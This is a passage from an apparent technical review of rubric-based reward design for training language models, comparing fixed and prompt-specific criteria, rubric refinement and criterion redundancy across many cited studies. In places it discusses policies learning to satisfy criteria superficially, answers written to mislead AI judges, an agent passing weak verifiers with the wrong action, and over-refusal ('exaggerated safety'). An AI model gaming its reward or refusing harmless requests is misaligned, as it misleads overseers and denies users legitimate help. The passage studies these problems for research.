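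Yu and colleagues have several leading models write criteria independently, and another model merges the lists. One model may include a requirement that another omits. The merging model then has to identify criteria that state the same requirement in different words.

### When a prompt is too open for a rubric

All of these methods have trouble with broad questions. *QUBRIC* includes a user's question about what testosterone level is safe for men. That question has so many acceptable answers that a rubric writer can hardly list what a good one must contain.

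Simply narrowing the question made matters worse. A model rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric required answers to give that exact number and mention the guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO would have had no differences in reward to learn from. For another prompt, the rewritten question asked for a definition from a specific glossary, and the rubric rewarded answers for stating that they had no access to it.

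To solve this, the researchers extract key points from several strong models' answers and build a realistic case around one or two of those points. They turned the testosterone question into a case about an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high reading. Ten of the 13 criteria for this case distinguished among the four sampled answers.

On ArenaHard, training on the rewritten questions produced the score of 76.5, while training on the original questions produced 68.6, below the starting score. Rewriting helps training, but it doesn't provide a rubric for the broad question the user actually asked. A steerable model receives many broad questions, like the request for the bereavement message, which dozens of quite different drafts would satisfy.

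### Rules for writing a criterion

*Chasing the Tail* and *QUBRIC* give their rubric writers similar instructions.

*Chasing the Tail* tells writers to limit each rubric item to one requirement and to split any item that joins two facts with "and". The bereavement rubric breaks this rule because "the user's father died on Sunday" contains both the death and the day. A draft that gives the wrong day would lose as much as a draft that never mentions the death. Splitting the item would let the death count for more than the day.

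Rubric items should not overlap, so that an answer loses credit for a given error only once. The bicarbonate rubric has an Essential item for using the right formula and an Important item for showing the calculation with that formula. An answer that reaches a safe dose some other way fails both. With the training weights, it loses 1.7 of the 5.3 points, or about a third of the reward.

A criterion is more concrete when it includes the facts needed to grade it. For example, "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" gives the judge the answer that "mentions the capital of Canada" leaves out. *QUBRIC* tested whether this matters by comparing four judges' verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4. Average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.72 for criteria that contained the necessary facts and 0.61 for criteria that relied on the judge's knowledge. Only 59 of the 5,386 criteria relied on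 the judge's knowledge, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared for all four judges.

Concrete criteria shift the risk of error from the judge to the rubric's writer. If the rubric gives the wrong city, every correct answer fails. *Chasing the Tail* therefore tells the model writing the rubric to include only criteria it is confident about.

*QUBRIC* warns against criteria that a policy can satisfy superficially, which are hard to avoid when grading tone. "Is warm" is vague, but "offers the user condolences" is so concrete that a policy could learn to satisfy it by putting one stock sentence at the top of an otherwise cold reply.

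*Chasing the Tail* suggests that a model should fail about half of the items in a rubric. *QUBRIC* similarly keeps only rubrics on which the untrained policy passes 20% to 50% of the items. Dropping this filter lowered the ArenaHard score from 76.5 to 69.7.

### Separating excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can follow all of these rules and still give many good answers the same score. *Chasing the Tail* argues that these ties matter more than errors in scoring poor answers, because training concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

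The argument starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is then proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, about 63% of the trained model's answers have rewards above 0.9, and fewer than 1% have rewards below 0.5.

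The reward may be wrong, however. Let f be the function that converts an answer's true quality into its reward, and assume that the true qualities are also spread evenly. The average true quality after training is then

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u. This average is also the trained policy's win rate against the starting model. With a correct reward, it approaches 1 as the penalty gets weaker. If the reward ranks the best 40% of answers in reverse order, it approaches only 0.6, because the answers with the highest reward are now the worst of that group. Reversing the worst 40% instead has no effect in the limit.

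The formula assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward, but real judges may favor long or confident answers. The formula still explains why a rubric that only catches obvious failures becomes less useful as the policy improves.

The proposed remedy refines the rubric using strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. The system scores a pool of answers from strong models, then prompts GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it captures the difference between the top two. It can then repeat the scoring and revision with the new rubric.

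In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also gives points for saying that the patient needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis and that the clot may affect other nerves. Only one answer says both, so the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

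Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics at different stages of refinement. The table shows how often each kind of rubric ranked two strong answers in the same order as GPT-4.1, followed by results after training on medical prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

| Rubric | Strong answers in the right order | Win rate | HealthBench score |
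|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined on four pairs from the stronger model | 49.2% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined on four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Ties count as errors in the first column of results, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubric did worse than guessing. Even so, the best rubrics ordered fewer than half of the strong pairs correctly. The pool of 16 models produced a better policy despite slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy on strong pairs can't fully explain how good the policy is.

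GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winning responses, which could favor policies whose outputs match its preferences. The HealthBench scores also improve, and they are a partial check because physicians wrote the criteria for that benchmark.

An ordinary reward model, which gives a single score and was trained here on GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own answers, led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 30.4%. Rubrics written from the prompt alone did slightly worse on both measures. In this experiment, writing separate criteria for every prompt beat the ordinary reward model only when the writer had strong answers to compare.

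Refinement also assumes that one of two strong answers is better. For one of their general-purpose prompt sets, the researchers left out creative and open-ended requests and kept prompts with an objectively better response. Two drafts of the bereavement message could be equally good and differ only in formality. Refinement might turn that difference into a criterion and train the policy towards one style for everybody, when formality should be a setting the user controls.

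## Fixed lists compared with task-specific criteria

Before rubric rewards became common, researchers at Anthropic asked whether a model needs specific rules. In Constitutional AI, a language model, rather than a human rater, judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its choices train the reward model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared principles about particular faults, such as a stated desire for power, with one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalized from the broad principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, but the specific principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

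That experiment dealt with harm, where one standard can plausibly cover every prompt. Later researchers asked a similar question about quality in general and let the criteria vary by task or prompt.

### The argument for varying the criteria

The argument has three premises:

1. Qualities matter unequally across tasks.
2. One label covers different requirements on different tasks.
3. Judges check a specific requirement more reliably than a general one.

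The conclusion is that criteria written for the task or the prompt give a better reward than a fixed list.

Hardly anyone disputes that a criterion's importance varies by task, but that alone doesn't require a different list for each task. If warmth matters in a condolence letter and not in a Python function, a designer can keep one list and change the weights, as a gating network does.

A gate can't solve the problem in the second premise. For the Python function, "correctness" includes keeping the items in order, and for the bereavement message it includes the day of the death. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to set the line length in a code editor to 50. The agent set a related option to 50 instead, and verifiers that checked only for the value 50 accepted the result. Other requirements aren't stated in the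 prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

A strong judge might work out such details when asked only whether an answer is good. Anthropic's largest models did something similar with one broad principle. The second premise therefore matters less as judges improve.

The *QUBRIC* tests provide some evidence for the third premise. Judges agreed more closely on criteria that contained the facts needed to check them, although very few criteria lacked those facts.

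Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, that whoever writes the criteria chooses the right ones. A judge can reliably check whether a letter has at most 80 words, but this doesn't help if the letter's length doesn't matter.

### The argument for a fixed list

With a fixed list, scores can keep the same meaning from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings usually gives scores within the raters' scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can therefore set a threshold and keep only the answers above it. Their best model trained on comparisons scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to about 2.7, so a developer can't set a threshold for it in the same way. Scores from prompt-specific rubrics aren't comparable across prompts either. GRPO doesn't need comparable scores, but a team needs them to filter data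 and to track a model's quality over time.

With a fixed list, raters also have only one scheme to learn, and the team can improve it as problems come up, as NVIDIA did when it clarified what coherence covers. A team has far less opportunity to notice and correct ambiguities in a criterion that applies to only one prompt.

A short list is also easier to inspect. Gunjal and colleagues wrote a generic list of four criteria as a baseline: the answer is correct, covers the essential parts of the question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. An auditor can read that list in a minute. Their prompt-specific rubrics for medicine contain 154,808 criteria. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 430 hours, not including the time to check them against medical sources.

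Finally, a fixed list doesn't depend on a model writing new criteria correctly for every prompt. The people who write the list can also make mistakes, and each mistake affects every prompt. But that repetition makes it easier to find than mistakes that differ from prompt to prompt.

### What happened when researchers trained on both

*Rubrics as Rewards* provides one of the closest comparisons. The table gives results from the July 2025 version, all obtained with the same starting model and judge. For methods that use criteria, "weighted sum" means explicit aggregation and "overall rating" means implicit aggregation.

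| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no criteria | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Four generic criteria, weighted sum | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Prompt-specific rubric by o3-mini, weighted sum | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt-specific rubric by GPT-4o, weighted sum | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Prompt-specific rubric by o3-mini, overall rating | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Prompt-specific rubric by GPT-4o, overall rating | 31.9% | 36.6% |

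The fair comparison is among the three weighted sums, one using the generic list and two using prompt-specific rubrics written by different models. On HealthBench, the prompt-specific rubrics beat the generic list by 0.9 and 5.1 points. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the generic list scored slightly higher than both. The science scores are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 5 points over four repeated tests, so they don't show that the generic list is better, but they also give no sign that specific criteria helped.

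How the judge used the criteria mattered at least as much as whether they were task-specific. With o3-mini's rubrics, switching from a weighted sum to an overall rating raised the HealthBench score by 5.5 points. If a study compared a generic list scored by weighted sum with a specific rubric scored by overall rating, that gain would wrongly appear to come from the specific criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues found a larger difference when they trained on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own prompts. The policy scored 29.0% with generic criteria and 37.2% with prompt-specific ones. This experiment tested overall ratings, but it favored the specific rubrics in another way, because o3-mini saw a reference answer when it wrote them. Some of the gap may come from the information in that answer.

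On HealthBench, training with the generic list scored about 5 points higher than training with a judge's rating without criteria. Using rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone added another 3 points, and also giving that model the reference answer added 4 or 5 more. These differences are approximate because the figures come from separate sets of runs.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, found a case where a fixed list was worse than no list. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to comment on research papers. It had to diagnose a weakness in a paper and then suggest a revision. After the model had learned to imitate good comments, they continued training with GRPO and one of three rewards:

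- a fixed rubric that applied to every paper
- a direct rating by a judge, without a rubric
- a rubric for the particular weakness in the particular paper

GPT-5.4 then scored the trained models:

| Training | Diagnosis, technical accuracy | Diagnosis, overall | Revision, actionability | Revision, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
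| Direct rating | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Specific rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training on the fixed rubric lowered three of the four scores. Ma and colleagues argue that generic criteria can't identify which evidence or experiment matters for a given paper. A policy might therefore learn to write comments that have the right form, for example by naming a section and proposing an experiment, but don't identify a real problem. A judge that rates comments directly can take into account whether the proposed experiment is relevant.

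The specific rubrics had further advantages. GPT-5.4 wrote each one after reading a human-written reference, a reference of its own and several outputs from the model before this stage of training, so it could target mistakes the model was making. A fixed rubric could also include common mistakes, so a better one might have done less badly.

GPT-5.4 also supplied the content rewards and graded the results, which may exaggerate the gains. People preferred the finished system overall to GPT-5.1 in 55.1% of diagnosis comparisons and 56.8% of revision comparisons, counting ties as half. But they didn't compare the models trained with different rewards, so the ranking in the table depends only on GPT-5.4's grades.

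Both experiments test fixed lists with very few broad criteria or one list per task. Neither included a list of 20 well-tested dimensions with a gate, which might do better.

### When written criteria make a judge worse

The fourth premise, that the writer chooses the right criteria, is the weakest part of the argument for variation. *RubricBench* tests it on 1,147 pairs of answers. Experts wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues then had each judge choose between the answers under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric the judge wrote itself, and the experts' rubric.

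The paper reports a 27% gap in accuracy between the experts' rubrics and the model-written ones. Since the judge stayed the same, the gap must come from the criteria. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed implied requirements, such as the rest breaks on the walking tour. Extra computing power during judging kept helping with the experts' rubrics but soon stopped helping with the models' own.

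Even so, model-written rubrics were better than none on this test. Rubric-based judges chose correctly in about 58% of pairs, while earlier reward models and judges were correct in 40% to 47%, which is worse than guessing. The scores are low because the team selected pairs with complicated instructions, faulty reasoning or a worse answer that looked better, for instance by being at least 1.5 times as long or sounding more confident.

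On ordinary comparisons, the result was the opposite. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tested one judge on three general benchmarks. The judge averaged 87.0 without a rubric and 78.5 with rubrics it wrote from the prompt. According to the paper, the score fell because these criteria replaced the judge's overall impression, which was already quite accurate, with something less accurate. The paper's own method, which learns better rubrics, scored 87.2, barely higher than using no rubric.

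The two results are compatible if criteria help mainly when overall impressions are misleading, which they aren't in most comparisons in a general benchmark. During training, however, a policy may learn to write answers that impress the judge, and these could come to resemble the *RubricBench* pairs. Specific criteria might then become more useful as training goes on, though neither benchmark tests this directly.

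If criteria help only on some prompts, a system could use them selectively. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models and six methods of writing checklists, for 48 combinations. Each model judged each case ten times without a checklist, and used one only when its ten verdicts varied by more than a set amount.

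Selective use led to statistically significant differences in 20 of the 48 combinations when the task was to choose between two answers, but to none when the task was to score single answers from 1 to 5. The second result is more relevant to rubric rewards, which usually score one answer at a time. But the scoring test could easily have missed a modest improvement, because it had only 250 answers and the human scores used as the standard were inconsistent, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

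This study doesn't support abandoning checklists either. When the models chose between two answers, six of the eight did worst with no checklists at all. That test set includes answers written to mislead AI judges, so this result fits the pattern in *RubricBench*. No single method of writing checklists was best across models and tasks.

Furuhashi and colleagues also found that checklist items that didn't help predict human scores often matched items people had written. People apparently write checklist requirements that have little effect on the scores they give. A low correlation with human ratings is therefore not enough reason to delete a criterion.

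### How NVIDIA moved away from five attributes

NVIDIA's later datasets look like a gradual retreat from a fixed list, but each change had its own purpose:

| Dataset or method | What people supplied | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | five ratings per answer | train a reward model with separate attributes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | an overall preference and a written reason, alongside the ratings | compare ratings with preferences on the same data |
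| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | an overall preference and a written reason | cover harder and more varied tasks |
| RLBFF (2025) | written feedback, from which a model extracts principles | make the standards behind human feedback explicit |

Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer2-Preference to find out whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. The best models trained on each performed about equally on RewardBench, scoring 93.0 with ratings and 92.7 with comparisons. The best ratings model was trained only on helpfulness.

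The paper prefers one score for a practical reason, which is that attributes can't conflict and nobody has to choose weights for them. But it still recommends attribute scores for filtering data and for helping human reviewers, who can see, for example, that an answer is long but simple. Combining the two types of training gave the best result, a score of 93.7 when the helpfulness model was trained further on comparisons.

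The written reasons were less useful at this stage. A judge trained to write a full reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The paper cautions that there were fewer than 7,000 training examples and that raters had written their reasons without a set structure.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) then collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. About 22% concern code and 20% concern conversations in languages other than English, both of which the earlier dataset had excluded. Raters gave one preference and explained it in 10 to 50 words. Those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering.

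Here the criteria began to vary by task in the raters' guidelines, but not in the labels. For code, raters also considered whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. For prompts in languages other than English, they penalized answers in the wrong language. The single preference label therefore reflects different criteria for code than for a general question.

This variation didn't noticeably harm agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.897 for code, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for other languages. As with the earlier datasets, these figures come from heavily filtered data, so they are weak evidence of how often raters initially disagreed.

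*RLBFF* (2025) brought back separate criteria in a more flexible form. NVIDIA's researchers used a model to extract yes/no principles from people's written feedback, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. Their reward model takes a principle and an answer and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. Users can supply their own principle when they use the model, which an overall preference score doesn't allow.

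This sequence is therefore weak evidence that fixed attributes failed. NVIDIA first found that a single score was simpler and about as accurate, then needed different guidelines once it added code and other languages, and finally returned to named qualities because a single preference doesn't include the reasons for it. The last step matters most for a steerable model because a user can't adjust a quality that the reward model doesn't score separately.

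### Combining fixed and specific criteria

The best direct test of a mixed design involves agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* gives criteria at two levels to a verifier, which decides from screenshots of an attempt whether the agent completed its task.

The coarse level is a fixed rubric for each of eight task families, such as finding information, deleting things or sending a message. Xiong and colleagues had a language model draft these rubrics from 232 recorded attempts with known outcomes and revise them when they led to wrong verdicts. For each new instruction, a model picks the family and, if needed, adds one or two fine criteria, each of which must be based on an explicit phrase or value in the instruction.

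They removed each level in turn and tested the verifier on 1,409 attempts. F1 is a score that falls if the verifier either accepts failures or rejects successes:

| Criteria | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task family and instruction | 86.9% | 86.6 |
| Task family only | 84.9% | 84.6 |
| Instruction only | 85.2% | 84.6 |
| Neither | 81.5% | 80.7 |

Either level of criteria alone raised F1 by 3.9 points, and the two together raised it by 5.9, so each adds 2.0 points to the other. The combined gain would have been 7.8 points if the levels had caught entirely different mistakes, so they partly overlap. Removing the fine criteria lowered the verifier's accuracy by 2.0 points, or 28 attempts. That loss would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the two versions gave different verdicts on fewer than about 200 attempts, which is plausible for the same model with similar prompts.

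For example, one task required an agent to add text to the top of a note, but the agent put it below the existing text. Other verifiers accepted the attempt because the text was in the note. This verifier's family rubric included a check of the edited item, and the fine criteria specified that the text had to be at the top.

The ablation used only one judge model. A broader test compared the full two-level method with ZeroGUI, a verifier that uses a fixed template for all tasks. The two-level method had a higher F1 with all eight judge models, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Its average F1 was 86.6, compared with 84.9 for ZeroGUI. The two methods also used different screenshots from each attempt, so the criteria may not account for the whole difference.

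The evidence that this leads to a better policy is thin. An agent succeeded on 23.93% of tasks after training with the two-level verifier and 23.08% after training with the next best verifier. These percentages are consistent with a test of 117 tasks, in which case the difference would be one task. The larger claimed gain of 4.23 points comes from comparing the result with an untrained agent's score from another paper.

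In medicine, *Health-SCORE* (2026) proposes reusable criteria that are more detailed than a general list but aren't specific to one conversation. These criteria can be included in a model's instructions to guide its answers to new questions. Criteria written for a single example can't be used this way, and they transfer poorly to other examples.

Safety is a good candidate for a check that applies to every prompt. In the safety category of RewardBench 2, *Support Vector Rubrics* scored 72.4 and Skywork, a single-score reward model trained on dedicated safety data, scored 96.7. For precise instructions, the rubrics scored 81.9 and Skywork scored 64.1. A developer could apply a separately trained safety score to every prompt and write specific criteria only for what the user asked.

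Applied to the two example prompts, a design with three levels might look like this:

| Level | The Python function | The bereavement message |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | safe; correct; follows the instructions | the same three |
| Task family | passes the existing tests; is readable | suits a workplace; makes one clear request |
| This prompt | returns the items in their original order | gives Sunday as the day of the death |

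Lasting user settings fit the upper two levels. A user could ask for more comments in all code or more warmth in all personal messages. The system can hide the criteria for a single prompt and discard them after scoring the answer.

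## How many criteria one prompt needs

A rubric with both general and specific criteria can count the same fault twice. In the three-level design for the bereavement message, a draft that gives the wrong day fails both "gives Sunday as the day of the death" and "correct". A longer rubric may have better *coverage*, meaning it includes more of what matters, but it may also have more *redundancy*, meaning it counts the same thing more than once. The number of criteria alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

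### Coverage and double counting

Under the six-item bereavement rubric, the formal reply scored 0.85 and the warm reply, which invents a long illness, scored 0.74. Suppose the rubric writer keeps the item about condolences and adds two more, "acknowledges the user's loss" and "expresses sympathy before giving the draft", with all three weighted 0.7. One opening sentence, such as "I'm so sorry about your father", satisfies all three.

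| Rubric | Items | Total weight | Formal reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| With two more items about sympathy | 8 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Without the item about medical details | 5 | 3.7 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The overlapping items raise the weight of sympathy from 0.7 to 2.1 and its share of the total from 15% to 35%. The warm reply now wins, although nobody decided that condolences should outweigh a false statement about the father's health. Leaving out the item about medical details also puts the warm reply ahead, because the rubric no longer covers that reply's worst fault.

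Overlapping items usually disagree on some answers, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose m items have the same weight w, their verdicts have the same standard deviation σ across a group of answers, and each pair of verdicts correlates at ρ. The standard deviation of their combined contribution to the reward is

wσ√(m + m(m − 1)ρ)

If an item has weight w and its scores have standard deviation σ within a group, its weighted score has standard deviation wσ. For the sum of three such items, the standard deviation is 3wσ if they always agree and about 2.4wσ if each pair correlates at 0.5. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so three items correlated at 0.5 still have more than twice the influence of one.

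If three criteria all measure sympathy, a designer can merge them or give each a third of the original weight. Keeping all three helps if the judge's errors on them are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. With implicit aggregation, duplicates don't add up automatically, but the judge may still give sympathy more weight because it appears three times.

### What more rubrics added for an image judge

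The clearest gain from using more criteria comes from judging images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts with pairs of images where the preferred one is already known. For each pair, a model writes K candidate rubrics that explain the preference through separate criteria. Another model call checks whether each rubric leads to the right choice, and the system revises those that fail, up to five times. About 87% pass on the first attempt, and the system eventually discards fewer than 4%.

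A language model then merges the remaining candidates into one rubric, organized in levels from the overall match with the prompt down to local details. The judge uses this rubric for every new pair.

The paper tests different values of K on HPDv3, a large collection of people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model:

| Candidate rubrics per training pair | Accuracy |
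|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

Going from one candidate to five raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, but going from five to 20 added another 4.2, and accuracy was still rising at 20. The paper uses five by default because writing and checking more candidates takes more computation, but it recommends 20 when accuracy matters most. Most of the extra computation happens once, before judging begins, since each comparison still takes one call with the stored rubric.

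According to the paper, accuracy rose because additional rubrics cover aspects of quality that the others miss. That is plausible, but K is the number of candidates merged into the final rubric, and the judge applies only that final rubric. Merging 20 candidates per pair might produce a longer rubric or just a better one, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge should apply 20 criteria to one prompt.

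Better information helped more than additional candidates. In another test with the default of five, the model writing the rubrics also received examples of people's choices with reasons, and accuracy reached 85.0%. These examples came from the benchmark's training data, so they may have taught the model the tastes of that group of raters.

### What surplus criteria cost

Liu and colleagues tested the opposite change by removing criteria from rubrics that a model had written in a single step. Most of these rubrics had at least seven criteria. The researchers randomly removed some from the training data, along with the explanations attached to them, then retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on a validation set:

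| Column in the published table | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.65% | n/a |
| Del 0 | 95.70% | +0.05 |
| Del 1 | 95.23% | −0.42 |
| Del 2 | 95.37% | −0.28 |

Liu and colleagues write that they removed one to three criteria, which matches the column labels only if the labels count from zero. If "Del 0" means that they removed nothing, the 0.05-point difference is the effect of retraining alone. Either way, accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points, and it didn't fall steadily as they removed more criteria.

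Many of the criteria were therefore probably unnecessary for training this reward model. The test can't distinguish redundant criteria from irrelevant ones, since removing either kind would do little harm. A criterion missing from one example may appear in many others, so the model could still learn it. The baseline was wrong on only 4.35% of comparisons, so a drop of 0.42 points in accuracy means about a tenth more errors.

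Random removal also mixes harmless deletions with damaging ones. For example, removing one of the bereavement rubric's three sympathy items doesn't reduce its coverage, but removing its only item about invented medical details does.

Poor criteria may do more harm when a policy trains on them. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing*, trained a small network to decide, at each step of a mathematics problem, whether to accept a small model's work or have a larger model redo it. Part of the reward came from a rubric that a model wrote for each problem. Before using a criterion, they tested it on about 1,200 recorded attempts. To pass, its scores had to:

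- correlate with which attempts were preferable, after allowing for cost and whether the final answer was right
- vary enough between attempts
- reveal little about whether the final answer was right, since the reward already included that

The first test becomes stricter as a rubric grows, because a longer rubric is more likely to contain a criterion that correlates by chance. The strongest correlation needs a p-value below 0.01 in a rubric of five criteria and below 0.0025 in a rubric of 20.

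Without this filtering, the trained system's average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on MATH-500 and by 1.8 points on OmniMath, two sets of mathematics problems. The drops were the same with a different large model. The researchers attribute them to noisy or redundant criteria. Noise is the more likely cause, because each criterion is tested separately, so two identical criteria could both pass.

### Longer and shorter lists of principles

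In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether using more principles made a model's answers less harmful. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. The model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time under one randomly drawn principle. Using more principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were, as scored by a model trained on people's preferences.

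This result provides little evidence about how many criteria to apply at once, because each rewrite used one principle regardless of the list's length. Many of the 16 principles were also similar, so a longer list may have added little coverage. A general harmlessness score might also miss a gap concerning one particular harm, and *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

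Bai and colleagues write in a figure caption that more principles made the rewritten answers more diverse, which helps later training. In the main text, however, they say only that they expect this effect and that they didn't study it quantitatively.

In the next stage, a model compared pairs of answers, again using one randomly chosen principle for each pair. Bai and colleagues observed that drawing from all 16 principles made the resulting preference model more robust than using the same principle throughout. Including similar principles can help because any odd effect of one principle's wording then influences only some of the labels. But they also give their shared topic more weight. If three of eight principles concern sympathy, sympathy will determine about three-eighths of the labels.

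*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened one such list, a set of 58 principles from Anthropic, to 15 with methods that psychologists use to shorten questionnaires. Llama-3-8B chose one answer from each pair, applying one principle at a time. Principles that usually led to the same choices were probably redundant. The researchers removed near-duplicates and grouped the remaining principles into clusters by their correlations. They then kept the principles that were well connected to others and fell into the same cluster when they repeated the analysis on resampled data.

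They trained one model with each list and compared both with the model they had started from:

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 selected principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge and reasoning, MMLU | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

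The model trained on the shorter list was much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It did slightly better on exaggerated safety, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, and slightly worse on misuse and mathematics. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with 15 randomly chosen principles, so the jailbreak result could come from careful selection, from having fewer principles or from chance. Fewer principles could help by giving each one more examples. If each of the 11,230 training conversations used one principle, each principle had an average of about 750 examples on the short list and 190 on the long one.

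There is more direct evidence that the omitted principles were redundant. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's under each of the 58 principles. The average win rate was 45.5% for the model trained with all 58 and 45.9% for the one trained with 15. Leaving out 43 principles therefore didn't lower average adherence to the full set.

However, both models lost to the starting model more often than they won. When judged by a principle about ethical sensitivity, which was on both lists, they won less than a quarter of the time. Listing a principle was evidently not enough to make the models follow it.

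The selection also depended on a weak judge, Llama-3-8B. In the helpfulness data, its choice of the more helpful answer matched people's choices only 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some principles may have seemed redundant only because this judge couldn't tell them apart.

### Why the results differ

The studies count different things:

| Study | What the number counts | What one judgement or rewrite uses |
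|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | candidate rubrics per training pair | one merged rubric |
| Liu and colleagues | criteria in a training example | all the criteria that remain |
| Bai and colleagues | principles available to draw from | one principle |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | principles available to draw from | apparently one principle |

None of these studies establishes a best number of criteria for one prompt. VL-MDR came closer by varying the number of active dimensions. It performed best with three, but this may only reflect the three tags per question in its training data.

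Filtering could explain why extra rubrics helped in one study while extra criteria made little difference in another. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, each candidate rubric had to lead to the known preference, and the merging step could remove repetition while keeping any new criterion. Liu and colleagues removed criteria from lists that a model had written in one step, so more of those criteria were likely to be surplus.

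The number of criteria needed also depends on the judge, since a strong judge may detect a fault that the rubric omits. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro without a rubric was right 76.6% of the time, more often than Qwen3-VL-8B with 20 candidates per pair. The default rubrics raised Gemini's accuracy by 1.7 points and Qwen's by 3.0. But they raised GPT-5's by 3.7, so stronger judges don't always benefit less.

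Some domains also need more criteria than others. An image can have the right objects but the wrong layout, unreadable text or inconsistent shadows, and each fault may need its own criterion. General principles about harmlessness overlap much more, so fewer may be enough.

Reward design depends most on whether the reward will rank fixed answers or train a policy. Two fixed answers may differ in only one or two important ways. Liu and colleagues argue that preferences usually depend on a few factors, and their rubric for the company summary has two rules. During training, however, the policy keeps writing new answers, which may have faults that neither of the original two had.

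This makes it risky to delete a criterion just because every current answer passes it. If all 16 sampled bereavement drafts avoid invented medical details, the criterion against them has no immediate effect under GRPO. If later drafts begin to invent illnesses, that criterion will separate good drafts from bad ones, provided it is still in the rubric.

To check whether two criteria are redundant, a designer can try to describe an answer that passes one and fails the other. It is hard to find an important difference of this kind between "offers the user condolences" and "acknowledges the user's loss", so they should share one weight. To find missing criteria, people can read the highest-scoring answers. If they reject one because it mentions an illness the user never brought up, the rubric needs a criterion about invented details, even if it already has many items.

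## What training does when many criteria are added into one reward

Scoring each quality separately can help training because it shows what was wrong with an answer. If a two-page answer gets only a single low score, a developer can't tell from the score whether the answer contains a wrong date or repeats itself, and the training algorithm can't use that distinction.

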